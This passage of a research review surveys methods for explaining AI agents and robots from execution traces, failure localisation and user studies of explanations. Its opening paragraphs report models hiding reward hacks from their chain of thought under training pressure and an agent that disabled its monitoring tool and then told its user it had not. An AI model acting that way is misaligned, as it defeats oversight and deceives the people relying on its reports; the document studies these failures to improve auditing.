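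Training can make this evidence less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so an assessor who relied on the reasoning would have missed more than a third of them by the end.

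The assessor might also have thought that the model was improving. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small run that did not contribute to any released model, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The penalty probably caused the drop in hacking-related words, because the model kept mentioning hacks about as often in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning.

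A model's reasoning may become less revealing even when training penalises only its final answer. In toy experiments, the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that, when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, openly available models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Neither result shows how often this happens in commercial agents.

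OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some reassurance. If models find it hard to control what they write while reasoning, they will also find it hard to deliberately conceal a motive there. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control than other models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. A model can also leave things out without having this control. Training could have made the model in Google's run less likely to mention its shortcuts without giving it any intention of hiding them.

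Asking the agent afterwards is no more reliable. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent removed a monitoring tool from a program and then told its user that it had not. An explainer should therefore treat the agent's statements as claims to check against its tool calls and their results.

### Why feature importance falls short

The best-known methods for explaining machine-learning models estimate how much each feature of the input contributed to one output, without using a trace. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, and LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for similar inputs. For a loan application, either method might show that income mattered most and postcode hardly at all. Chaduvula and colleagues found that such rankings were stable on an ordinary classification task, with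 a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

An agent's mistake often happens long before its final output. Suppose an agent tells a traveller leaving on Sunday that the last train is at 18:40, which is the Saturday time. A feature-importance method applied to the answer would probably give most weight to "18:40" in the search results. That would correctly identify the source of the answer, but the agent made its mistake several steps earlier, when it typed the wrong date into the search.

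A developer could apply the method to every step. Chaduvula and colleagues say that this can be informative if the explanation also includes the actions available at each step, the state that influenced the choice, and some way to combine the steps into an account of the whole run. A developer who adds all of this has reconstructed most of a trace. Scores for a single step are still useful, since they may indicate which documents in the context affected the action.

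Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature importance with a checklist that a language model applies to a run's complete trace. The model marks whether the agent violated each item, such as choosing the right tool or recovering from errors, but is not told whether the run succeeded. The runs came from two sets of test tasks, one in airline customer service and one on the web. Feature importance could show which kinds of behaviour went with success across many runs, but only the checklist could reliably identify what the agent had done wrong in a particular run.

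One item on the checklist was whether the agent kept consistent track of the state of its task. An agent might make an error here by, for instance, cancelling a booking and later acting as if it were still active. Such errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and Chaduvula and colleagues report that they reduced the probability of success by 49 per cent. These figures show an association, and hard tasks could cause both the errors and the failures, so fixing the errors might help less than the 49 per cent figure suggests.

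### From a trace to a checked report

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, use the trace to write explanations for the people who use an agent. Their software does not ask a model to summarise the whole log. It first builds a structured report, in which every positive finding refers to a specific place in the trace, and writes the explanation from that. The process has six steps:

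1. Normalise: the software converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations. It labels each observation as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response, so that the agent's own words stay separate from what its tools returned.
2. Split the goal: a language model divides the user's request into requirements that someone could check independently. Some concern content, such as a date that the answer must include, and others concern form, such as a limit of one sentence.
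3. Extract: at each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had for them, with a pointer to the part of the trace that supports each proposal.
4. Validate: ordinary code checks that every pointer leads to a real entry of the right type, and discards proposals that fail. The software can also check whether the entry actually supports the requirement.
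5. Label: fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and give each requirement one of eight labels.
6. Narrate: a language model turns the report into an explanation of each step and a short summary. It receives only the report, and its instructions forbid it to add anything.

The third step requires the most interpretation. The model uses the agent's next actions to decide whether the agent treated a requirement as settled. For example, an agent that searches for a date again has presumably not settled on one, whereas an agent that puts a date in its answer has. Evidence can be internal (the agent's own notes or what it typed into a tool) or external (a tool's output or other feedback).

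For a requirement *r* at step *t*, the label is a function of three yes-or-no values:

*γ*ₜ(*r*) = *f*(*β*ₜ(*r*), *ε*ₜ^int(*r*), *ε*ₜ^ext(*r*))

Here *β* is 1 if the agent treated the requirement as settled, and the two *ε* values are 1 if there was internal or external evidence for it. A value stays at 0 unless a valid pointer supports it. Three such values have eight combinations:

| Treated as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
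|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | fully grounded |
| yes | yes | no | self grounded |
| yes | no | yes | externally grounded |
| no | no | no | genuine gap |
| yes | no | no | ungrounded |
| no | yes | no | missed internal evidence |
| no | no | yes | missed external evidence |
| no | yes | yes | missed recognition |

The agent's behaviour fits the evidence in the first four cases but not in the last four, where the agent either committed itself without evidence or failed to use evidence it had.

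### One trace, label by label

Suppose a user asks, "When did the Arden Bridge open, how long is it, who designed it, and can cyclists use it?" The bridge and the trace are invented.

| Step | What the agent did | What the trace then contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | searched for "Arden Bridge" | an encyclopedia page with the opening year, 1931 |
| 2 | searched for "Arden Bridge designer cycling" | a council page that allows cyclists on the bridge, and the agent's note "I recall it is 240 metres long" |
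| 3 | answered the user | "It opened in 1931 and is 240 metres long. Clara Venn designed it. I couldn't find out whether cyclists can use it." |

The request contains four requirements. After step 1, the agent has no evidence about the designer or cyclists and searches for both next, so each is a gap. The opening year is less clear, because the encyclopedia page supplies it and the agent does not search for it again, but the agent does not state at this point that it has the year. The extracting model labels the year "externally grounded" if it takes the agent's silence to mean that the year is settled, and "missed external evidence" otherwise.

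After step 2, the next action is the answer itself, which makes the agent's position on each requirement clear:

| Requirement | Treated as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | yes | no | yes | externally grounded |
| Length | yes | yes | no | self grounded |
| Designer | yes | no | no | ungrounded |
| Cyclists | no | no | yes | missed external evidence |

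Given this report, the narrator might write: "The agent took the opening year from an encyclopedia page and the length from memory. It named a designer, but nothing in the record supports the name. It said it could not find out about cyclists, but the council page it had retrieved contains that information." The user then knows which parts of the answer to check.

The labels indicate whether the trace supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Clara Venn may well have designed the bridge, since the model could have learned the name in training, and Vineis and colleagues state that they do not assess whether the final answer is correct. "Self grounded", the label given to the length, means only that the agent had stated the claim earlier. If the agent had written "I recall that Clara Venn designed it" before answering, the designer would also have been self grounded, and the mismatch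 would have disappeared without the agent learning anything new.

The label "externally grounded" doesn't show that the agent used the evidence either. The agent may have remembered the year 1931 and ignored the encyclopedia page. To find out, an assessor could remove the page from the context and rerun the last step several times, since a language model can answer differently each time. This would be a form of the replay that Debrief used for simulated pilots.

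The report also leaves out some of what Langley and colleagues wanted from an explainable agent. It records the goal, the actions and the evidence behind them, but not the options the agent considered or its criteria for choosing. For the hotel booking, it could show whether the agent had evidence that the chosen hotel met the user's requirements. If both hotels met them, the report would not explain why the agent preferred one.

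### How closely the reports match the traces

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. In 348 of them, the questions came from GAIA and required research, reasoning and tool use. In the other 200, they came from HotpotQA and required combining several facts. Vineis and colleagues built two of the three agents, one that alternates between reasoning and tool calls (ReAct) and one that plans, acts and reflects in a loop. The third was the agent whose GAIA runs Deshpande and colleagues had published in TRAIL.

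Vineis and colleagues compared their method with the obvious alternative of asking a language model for the whole report at once. They gave the model the same normalised trace, requirements and report format as their own method. Both methods used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so any difference came from the procedure.

For 32 traces, covering 12 questions, a human annotator read the original trace and filled in a reference report by hand. The score for a generated report is

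score = entries that match the reference ÷ all entries in the reference

where an entry describes one requirement at one step. The step-by-step method averaged 0.816 and direct prompting 0.061. The comparison covers 63 reports because direct prompting failed to produce one for one of the traces.

| Agent | Step-by-step method | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 0.842 | 0.057 |
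| TRAIL's agent | 0.644 | 0.046 |

The scoring counts a whole entry as wrong if it contains any discrepancy, including a pointer to the wrong piece of evidence. The first two steps of the bridge example have eight entries between them, so one wrong pointer would lower the score to 0.875. A model that made a small mistake in every entry would score zero even if most of its statements were true, and 74 per cent of the directly prompted reports did score zero. The result is strong evidence that the model could not fill in this detailed form in one attempt, but it does not mean that 94 per cent of what the model wrote was false.

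The score was lower for TRAIL's agent, even though its traces were short. They mostly contain the agent's own reasoning, without explicit calls to outside tools, so a method that compares what an agent did with what its tools returned probably has less evidence to use. For the ReAct agent, scores did not fall as traces grew longer, and the four traces with more than 30 steps averaged 0.940. Direct prompting scored zero on the long traces it could process.

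Direct prompting was also less dependable. Vineis and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts for each output. Their method always succeeded within that limit, but direct prompting failed to produce 14 of the 548 reports. When they asked the model to write an explanation directly from the raw trace, it failed for 99 traces, or 18 per cent. Some of these traces were too long for the free Gemini plan they used, which accepted about 250,000 tokens, so a paid plan might have avoided some of the failures.

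### Convincing narratives and a lenient judge

Users would normally read the narrative rather than the report. Vineis and colleagues compared three ways of producing it:

- the full method, with the checked report and the restricted narrator;
- the same narrator working from a report that the model had filled in directly;
- a single request to explain the raw trace.

People and another language model, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, rated the narratives. The table gives the percentage of positive ratings for the narratives that both rated. Where a cell has two figures, the first is from people and the second from the model.

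| Criterion | Full method (32) | Directly prompted report (31) | Raw trace (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly faithful to the trace (people only) | 100 | 87 | 48 |
| Complete | 94 / 94 | 48 / 71 | 70 / 100 |
| Well written | 94 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 57 / 48 |
| Good overall | 97 / 91 | 55 / 68 | 22 / 83 |

People preferred the full method's narratives to those written from the raw trace. On the 26 traces where they could compare the two, they rated the full method higher in 80 of 104 comparisons across the four criteria, equal in 23 and lower in one.

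In the middle column, people judged 90 per cent of the narratives faithful to the report they came from, but rated only 55 per cent good overall. The narrator had followed its instructions and accurately described a poor report. It is therefore important to check the report before anyone writes from it.

People and the model judge disagreed most about narratives written from the raw trace. People rated 22 per cent of these narratives good overall (31 per cent counting three more that the model did not rate), while the model approved 83 per cent. The model also rated all of them complete, while people judged nearly half unfaithful to the trace. Across all three methods, the model identified only 11 of the 33 narratives that people had rated poor overall. Vineis and colleagues suggest that people and the model may weigh fluency, apparent completeness and support in the trace differently.

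This leniency matters because developers often use model judges to avoid the cost of human ratings. On the full set of traces, the judge's completeness ratings barely differed between the full method and the raw-trace narratives, with 395 ties in 417 comparisons, whereas people's ratings had differed by more than half a rating category. Someone with only the judge's scores would have greatly underestimated what the checked report contributes.

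The judge assessed faithfulness better when it compared each narrative with the checked report. With the report, it rejected 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace, but the published percentages imply that it also rejected about 20 that people had accepted. A developer could use it to select narratives for a person to check, though more than half of those it rejected would be acceptable.

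All of these traces come from agents answering questions, and what a good answer must contain is fairly easy to list. An agent that edits software or manages someone's email also has to respect limits that nobody stated, such as not writing to a client without permission, and a requirement missing from the list gets no label. The human ratings cover only 12 questions. Vineis and colleagues also stress that the method can explain only what the log contains.

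### Locating failures for developers

A developer whose agent has failed usually wants to find the faulty step and may not need an account of the rest. Deshpande and colleagues built TRAIL to measure how well language models can find such steps. It contains 148 traces, some from an agent answering GAIA questions and others from an agent fixing software bugs in the SWE-bench tasks. Four people with software engineering and debugging experience marked 841 errors, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace.

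The errors fall into three groups. Reasoning errors include inventing facts and choosing the wrong tool. Planning and coordination errors include drifting from the goal and needlessly repeating the same call. System errors, such as a service refusing a request, were rare. Wrongly formatted output and failures to follow instructions made up 42 per cent of all errors, partly because Deshpande and colleagues had given the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as length limits, to provoke mistakes.

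To score a point, a model has to name both the right location and the right type of error. In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18 per cent on the GAIA traces, 5 per cent on the software traces, and 11 per cent overall. Length was part of the problem, as the software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not take in the full traces.

Newer models alone have not solved this. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in two ways. In the first, it read the whole trace and listed the errors. In the second, their software split the trace into individual model calls and tool calls for GPT-5.4 to judge separately, with further checks on the whole run.

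| Method | GAIA traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, divided trace | 61.6% | 63.8% |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method is the bottleneck, not the model. Their comparison supports this and agrees with Vineis and colleagues' finding that a model does much better when it works through a trace in small pieces. But the size of the gain depends on the measure. The table gives the percentage of reported errors that match the annotators' in both place and type, which doesn't penalise a checker for errors it misses. On a measure that penalises missed errors but considers only error type, GPT-5.4 improved from 0.434 to 0.547 on the GAIA traces and from 0.504 to 0.698 on the software traces. Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, the company that developed the method.

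One example shows why the checks on the whole run are necessary. An agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. Annotators marked four errors in the run: a badly formed tool call, poor search results, repeated fruitless calls, and the invented figures. When GPT-5.4 judged each call separately, it found only the badly formed call and the invented figures. The checks on the whole run found every error except the badly formed call.

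The faulty step is often some way before the one where the failure becomes visible. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, addresses this for groups of agents that pass work to one another. The software turns the log into a graph in which each action is a node. It draws a link between consecutive actions by the same agent, between sending a message and receiving it, and between producing a piece of data and using it. Starting from the visible error, it follows the links backwards to collect possible causes, then ranks them by a weighted score:

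score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

Position covers how early the action came and how far it is from the error, and structure covers how many other actions it is connected to. The last three terms use signs such as the word "error" in the text, a switch between agents, or hedging.

In one of Wang's examples, a group of agents writes a report on research into transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. At step 3, an agent misreads the papers and writes that other methods are replacing attention, a central part of the design. The next agent writes that the field is moving away from attention, and a third concludes that transformers are becoming obsolete. The contradiction with recent results becomes apparent only at step 6. AgentTrace correctly identified step 3 as the source of the error, while GPT-4 chose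 step 4, where the second agent had repeated the mistake.

Wang tested the software on 550 artificial failures. It ranked the true cause first in 94.9 per cent of them, compared with 68.5 per cent for GPT-4, which was an old model by 2026. It took 0.12 seconds per trace, while GPT-4 took 8.3. But Wang had placed 60 per cent of the faults at step 2 or 3 and only 10 per cent at step 7 or later, and a program that used only the position of each action still found 87.3 per cent of the causes. Wang argues that early mistakes do more damage in real systems too, which is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well the software would work where faults are distributed differently.

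The term "causal graph" also overstates what the links show. In Wang's test, 61 per cent of them only connected one action to the same agent's next action, which shows the order of the actions but not whether one depended on the other. The known causes are credible because Wang confirmed, for each artificial failure, that removing the fault prevented the error. A developer investigating a real failure would have to run the same check on the step that the software ranks first.

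Real failures may also have more than one cause. Of the 28 cases in which AgentTrace did not rank the true cause first, 12 had several plausible causes. In one, an agent had searched with the wrong query and then applied too strict a filter to the results. An explanation that mentioned only one of these errors would be incomplete, because a developer would want to fix both.

AgentTrace needs an error to start from, so it can't help the user who asks about the hotel, because that booking had no error. The agent's sentence about the lift may be the only record of why it preferred one hotel to the other. An assessor can first check whether the results page mentioned lifts. If it did, the assessor can edit the page to give the cheaper hotel a lift, remove the agent's earlier reasoning from the context, and rerun the choice several times. If the agent still chooses the more expensive hotel as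 often as before, the missing lift probably didn't determine its choice.

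## Giving the answer and testing whether it helps

If reruns confirm that the missing lift decided the choice of hotel, the agent still has to tell someone. The traveller probably wants one sentence, while a developer may want every search and price, and either may ask a follow-up question. Langley and colleagues wanted agents to report at different levels of detail, but did not explain in their proposal how an agent should choose the level.

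### Setting the level of detail

A year before that proposal, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, gave a robot three settings for describing a journey. The robot escorts visitors and carries objects around three connected buildings. Its settings are:

- abstraction, the vocabulary it uses: map coordinates, distances and angles, left and right turns, or the names of rooms and corridors;
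- specificity, the amount of detail: one statement for the whole route, one for each floor, or one for each stretch;
- locality, the part of the route it covers: all of it, one floor or building, or the surroundings of one place.

Together they give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to describe a route. In one example, the robot travels from an office on the third floor to another on the seventh. A researcher who wants every detail gets seven statements, covering the first office, a corridor, the lift, a bridge, a kitchen, a second corridor and the destination. Someone who walked beside the robot and wants to know how far they went on the seventh floor gets "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

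To produce these descriptions, the software labels the route with landmarks, selects the part the listener asked about and divides it into segments. It fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then". On 24 routes, the most detailed descriptions averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the least detailed averaged 10 to 18. Rosenthal and colleagues measured only the length and content of the descriptions, not whether anyone found them useful.

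The descriptions contain no reasons. They also come from the planned route, because the method treats planned and completed journeys alike. If the robot found the bridge closed and went another way, a description based on the plan would include a corridor it never entered. To get an accurate report, a builder has to supply the execution trace instead of the plan.

Zhu, Perera and colleagues, in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, built a similar system for a humanoid robot's work in a kitchen. Sridharan and Meadows, who had both worked on the 2017 proposal, objected in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) that a setting such as locality, which selects part of a route, has no obvious meaning for a robot that bakes biscuits. They proposed three more general settings.

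The abstraction setting determines how coarsely the robot describes the world. It might refer to rooms and books, or to the cells of a floor grid and the parts of a book. Specificity determines which considerations the robot mentions. A robot that took the longer of two corridors might mention only that the shorter one was crowded, or also mention its energy level and its ability to move safely. Verbosity determines how fully the robot answers. When asked about a plan, it might give only the last action, all the actions, or all the actions with their preconditions and effects.

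The table shows how a simulated robot described the same delivery at two levels of abstraction.

| Moment | Rooms and whole objects | Grid cells and parts of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the study | "I moved to the study." | "I moved to cell c2 in the study", and later to cell c4 |
| Collecting the book | "I picked up a large robotics book from table1." | It picked up the book, which had a soft cover, by its spine. |
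| Handing it over | "I gave the large robotics book to the engineer." | the same sentence, after the robot names its cell in the office |

The engineer who ordered the book doesn't need the right-hand column, but someone investigating why the robot dropped the book would want to know how the robot held it.

### Follow-up questions

The robot uses default settings until the person asks for something different. A phrase such as "very briefly" lowers the verbosity, and a request for more detail makes the robot answer in terms of cells instead of rooms.

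In the biscuit example, a person twice asked the robot to be more concise. The first time, it replaced descriptions such as "the yellow small ingredient bowl" with labels such as "bowl5", which saved words but made the account harder to follow for anyone who didn't know which bowl that was. The second time, it merged several pouring steps into one statement about mixing the ingredients, which probably helped.

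The software also raises and lowers specificity and verbosity together, so a person who asks for fewer words also gets fewer considerations. On the bridge mission, this could remove the battery forecast, which was the reason the robot went home. A safer design would always keep the deciding reason and shorten the rest.

People may also ask why the robot believes something. In one exchange, a person asks why it thinks an encyclopedia is in the study. The robot replies that it first assumed the book was in the library, saw it in the study at step 4, and inferred that it had been there all along. Sridharan and Meadows present exchanges like this as demonstrations and leave studies with human participants for later work.

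How much detail to give also depends on what the listener already knows. The system in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) searches a store of concepts the user has met before and adjusts the explanation to fit. Searching with the text of the upcoming explanation worked better than searching with the user's question. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" depends on whether the apple was out of reach or the robot never saw it, so the robot has to find the reason before it can judge how much to explain.

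### Questions the agent has to ask

Some questions are too vague to answer without clarification. *Answer me this* (Mota and Sridharan, 2021) describes a simulated robot that rearranges objects on a table. After it has put a red cube and a yellow cube on the table at different times, a person asks, "Why did you put the cube on the table?" The cubes have the same size and shape, so the robot asks which colour the person means. When the person says yellow, the robot explains that it had to put a cylinder on the green cube, which had the yellow cube on top of it.

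To choose its question, the robot applies three tests in order:

1. It prefers attributes that leave the fewest objects matching the description.
2. Among those, it prefers a question with as few attributes as possible, because long questions are more likely to confuse people.
3. If several questions remain, it chooses the attribute with the highest rank.

The rank is a weighted sum:

rank = *α* × human preference + *β* × detection complexity

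With *α* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, the paper's sample values give colour a score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, size 0.50 and shape 0.36. A higher "detection complexity" raises the rank, so it presumably measures how easily the robot can recognise the attribute.

The robot can also use what it knows to narrow the options. When told to put a mug on "the yellow object", it rules out a duck with an uneven surface and a cylinder with things on top of it, then asks whether the person means the yellow block. This saves time, but the guess can be wrong. In another exchange, the robot suggested the duck when the person meant the cylinder. That person corrected it, but a witness trying to recall an accident might accept a wrong suggestion, so an open question would be better in an investigation.

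Mota and Sridharan tested the method on 200 simulated scenes, with up to ten objects matching the person's words. The method typically needed one question, while choosing attributes at random needed at least two. The software counted each extra attribute as another exchange, so the result does not show whether people could answer the questions.

People may find the most informative question hard to answer. Suppose the bridge robot turned round four times, once on each of four days, three times on the river road and once on the ridge track. A supervisor asks, "Why did you turn round?" If all four occasions are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The expected reduction from each question, called its information gain, is

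- "Which day?": 2 − 0 = 2 bits, because the answer identifies the occasion;
- "Which road?": 2 − ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits, because three occasions usually remain.

Asking about the day is better only if the supervisor remembers it. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, combine information gain with how easily people can answer. They argue that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain replies, which require more questions.

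A clarifying question can also give a false impression of what a robot is willing to do. If a robot is told to break a window and asks "Which window?", it implies that it would break one. Jackson and Williams, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, warn that such automatic questions can misrepresent a robot's moral dispositions and weaken people's norms. Their robot checks whether each possible meaning of the order is acceptable before asking for clarification.

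### Templates or a language model

Once the agent has chosen what to say, it needs a way to put that into sentences. Templates limit it to statements that a developer anticipated, which makes its output easy to check. But a developer has to write new templates for each kind of task, and the results can be stilted. The pilots who used Debrief tolerated its clumsy English, but people without their expertise might not.

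Language models write more fluently and can combine many kinds of data. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, which uses a language model to narrate what a robot has experienced and helps people recover from the robot's failures more efficiently. But the model may add a reason of its own when it should only supply the wording. In the study of personalised explanations, the software gave the model a curated description of the robot's situation, and the researchers found the explanations truthful when they checked a tenth of them by hand. They attribute this to the curated input, so the result may not hold for a model that works from a raw log.

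Fixed procedures can also determine which reason the model looks for. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), people with severe motor impairments control a robot arm on a wheelchair. The robot keeps lists of known object types, objects it can currently locate, and actions blocked by an unmet condition. When the user wants the robot to do something it can't, such as grasp a pineapple, a language model follows a flowchart to find where the user's view of the situation differs from the robot's. A developer can inspect the path through the flowchart separately from the wording of the explanation.

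For most agents, the best design is probably close to that of Vineis and colleagues, in which a language model writes the explanation using only a report that ordinary code has already checked.

### Four measures that can disagree

Even a correct, well-worded answer may not help the listener. An assessor can measure four things:

| Measure | How to test it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | compare each reason with the decision record, then replay the decision without it | the record may be wrong, and a faithful answer may be unreadable |
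| Understanding | ask the listener questions with known answers | a listener can repeat a false explanation perfectly |
| Prediction | describe a new situation and ask what the agent will do | a listener can guess correctly from habit |
| Trust | use a questionnaire, or let people accept or overrule decisions | trust can rise in a system that does not deserve it |

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people whether they understand, which is easier but measures their confidence instead. Winikoff took one such question from a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, who warn in its title that subjective measures can be misleading.

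Langley and colleagues suggested testing whether people can predict what the agent will do, which is a more objective measure than ratings. An explanation can't easily pass this test just by sounding convincing, but the result depends on which situations are tested. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the bridge robot avoids enemy troops will still predict correctly whenever troops are near and the battery is low. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that better predictions do not show that people can spot false statements, so an assessor has to test that separately.

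The ability to assign blame may also differ from understanding. Winikoff reports that a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations of a self-driving car did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

Trust is the easiest measure to misread, because whether a rise in trust is good depends on the system. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 decisions, 20 of them bad, and a supervisor accepts or overrules each one.

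| | Good decisions accepted | Bad decisions accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70% |
| With explanation | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% |

Trust and overall accuracy both rise, but the supervisor lets through twice as many bad decisions. If bad decisions are dangerous, the explanations have made the supervisor worse at the job. This effect cannot show up in a study that includes only good decisions.

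### Winikoff's study

Winikoff tested whether people prefer contrastive answers and whether the answers affect trust, understanding and confidence in the system. The answers came from the method that filters a full explanation down to what separates the action from one alternative. Winikoff recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and received 161 responses. Excluding 30 people who failed at least one attention check and another 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust left 104 people, 50 men and 54 women. Most were under 35, and 38 had no programming experience.

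Each person in the survey received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, at random. The published averages imply that these groups had 35, 34 and 35 people. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. The table gives the reasons in each explanation and which explanation people preferred when they later saw both.

| What the system did | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation | Preferred |
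|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Took ingredients from the cupboard | had not collected the ingredients or everything it needed; wanted to collect everything; wanted to make pancakes; ingredients were at home | ingredients were at home | contrastive (*p* = 0.002) |
| 2. Mixed the ingredients by hand | wanted to make the mix; wanted to make pancakes; had no mixer | had no mixer | contrastive (*p* = 0.0001) |
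| 3. Flipped a pancake with a spatula | first side was ready; wanted to cook pancakes; wanted to make pancakes; had a spatula | had a spatula | full (*p* = 0.004) |
| 4. Flew towards a charging station | battery was low; had a goal to support rescue operations; was not at the station; had no new requests | did this instead of charging because it was not at the station | full (*p* = 0.00001) |
| 5. Gave supplies to a first responder | was at the responder's location; held the supplies; had a task to guide the responder; had a goal to support rescue operations; supplies were undelivered; battery was not low; had no new requests | did this instead of going to the depot because it was at the responder's location with undelivered supplies | neither (*p* = 0.29) |
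| 6. Flew towards the depot for supplies | had a task to guide the responder; had a goal to support rescue operations; supplies were undelivered; was not holding them; was not at the depot; had no new requests; battery was not low | was not holding the supplies; was not at the depot | neither (*p* = 0.81) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real preference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. In scenario 6, opinion was split, with one group favouring each explanation.

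After each scenario, people who had received an explanation rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding. Everyone rated the statement "I trust the autonomous system" from 1 to 7 and said whether the system had done what it should (yes, no or unsure). After the third scenario for each system, they completed a longer trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The side-by-side comparison came at the end and included the people who had received no explanations.

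The next table compares the contrastive group with the full-explanation group.

| Measure | Result for contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | no significant difference in any scenario |
| Suitable level of detail | no significant difference in any scenario |
| Self-rated understanding | higher only in scenario 2 (*p* = 0.041) |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | higher in scenario 1 (average 2.85 against 2.34, *p* = 0.005) and scenario 2 (2.85 against 2.51, *p* = 0.040) |
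| Trust in the pancake robot | median 3.5 against 3.0 (*p* = 0.009) |
| Trust in the drone | median 3.67 against 3.17 (*p* = 0.042) |

The group without explanations gave a median trust score of 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone. The full-explanation group's medians were lower, at 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which score belongs to which system. None of the differences in trust between the groups with explanations and the group without was significant. But in scenarios 3 and 4, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none (*p* = 0.010 and 0.012). People who read contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from those who read none.

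People's general trust in technology correlated more clearly with their trust in the two systems, at 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone.

### How much weight the results can bear

The preferences are the most reliable result, because all four significant ones remain significant after a standard correction for testing six scenarios. The comparisons between groups are less reliable. The table above summarises 26 tests, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the explanations made no difference. Five had p-values that low, but none remains significant after a strict correction for 26 tests.

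The drop in confidence is also uncertain. Winikoff corrected for comparing three groups, but apparently not for repeating the comparison in six scenarios. Multiplying the smaller *p*-value by six gives about 0.06. Winikoff writes in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but only the drop in confidence was significant.

Winikoff suggests that explanations may lower confidence when they are too long or complex. The scenarios do not fit this well, because the full explanations in scenarios 5 and 6 had seven reasons each and caused no significant drop, while those in scenarios 3 and 4 had only four. Another possible cause is repetition. Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and suspected this was because the explanations repeated what people already knew. The explanation in scenario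 3 repeated that the first side was ready and that the robot had a spatula, which people had already read. But the explanation in scenario 1 was also repetitive and caused no significant drop.

An explanation's content may matter more than its length. In scenario 4, the drone had accepted a request to guide a responder but flew off to recharge, and its explanation included the statement "I have not received any new requests". Some readers may have wondered whether it had forgotten the request it had accepted. An assessor could test this guess by removing the statement from the explanation.

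Scenario 4 also shows why people sometimes prefer the full explanation. The low battery was a reason both for flying to the station and for the alternative, charging the battery, so the filter removed it. The remaining explanation is correct but leaves out the fact most people would want. Winikoff gives a similar account of scenario 3, where the alternative was to toss the pancake. The explanation did not mention tossing, and people who had not thought of it may have wondered why the robot left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the alternative.

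The full explanations in scenarios 5 and 6 both include the drone's false reason, the task of guiding the responder. The contrastive explanations omit it, yet the quality ratings for the two types of explanation did not differ significantly. With about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no evidence that a developer could spot a false reason from quality ratings.

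Finally, Winikoff's scenarios included no errors. All six actions were sensible, so higher trust was appropriate and there was little to explain. Whether people want an explanation may depend on what happened. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, 186 people watched 16 videos of seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do. The study ranks the situations by how strongly people wanted an explanation.

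### When a social robot explains itself

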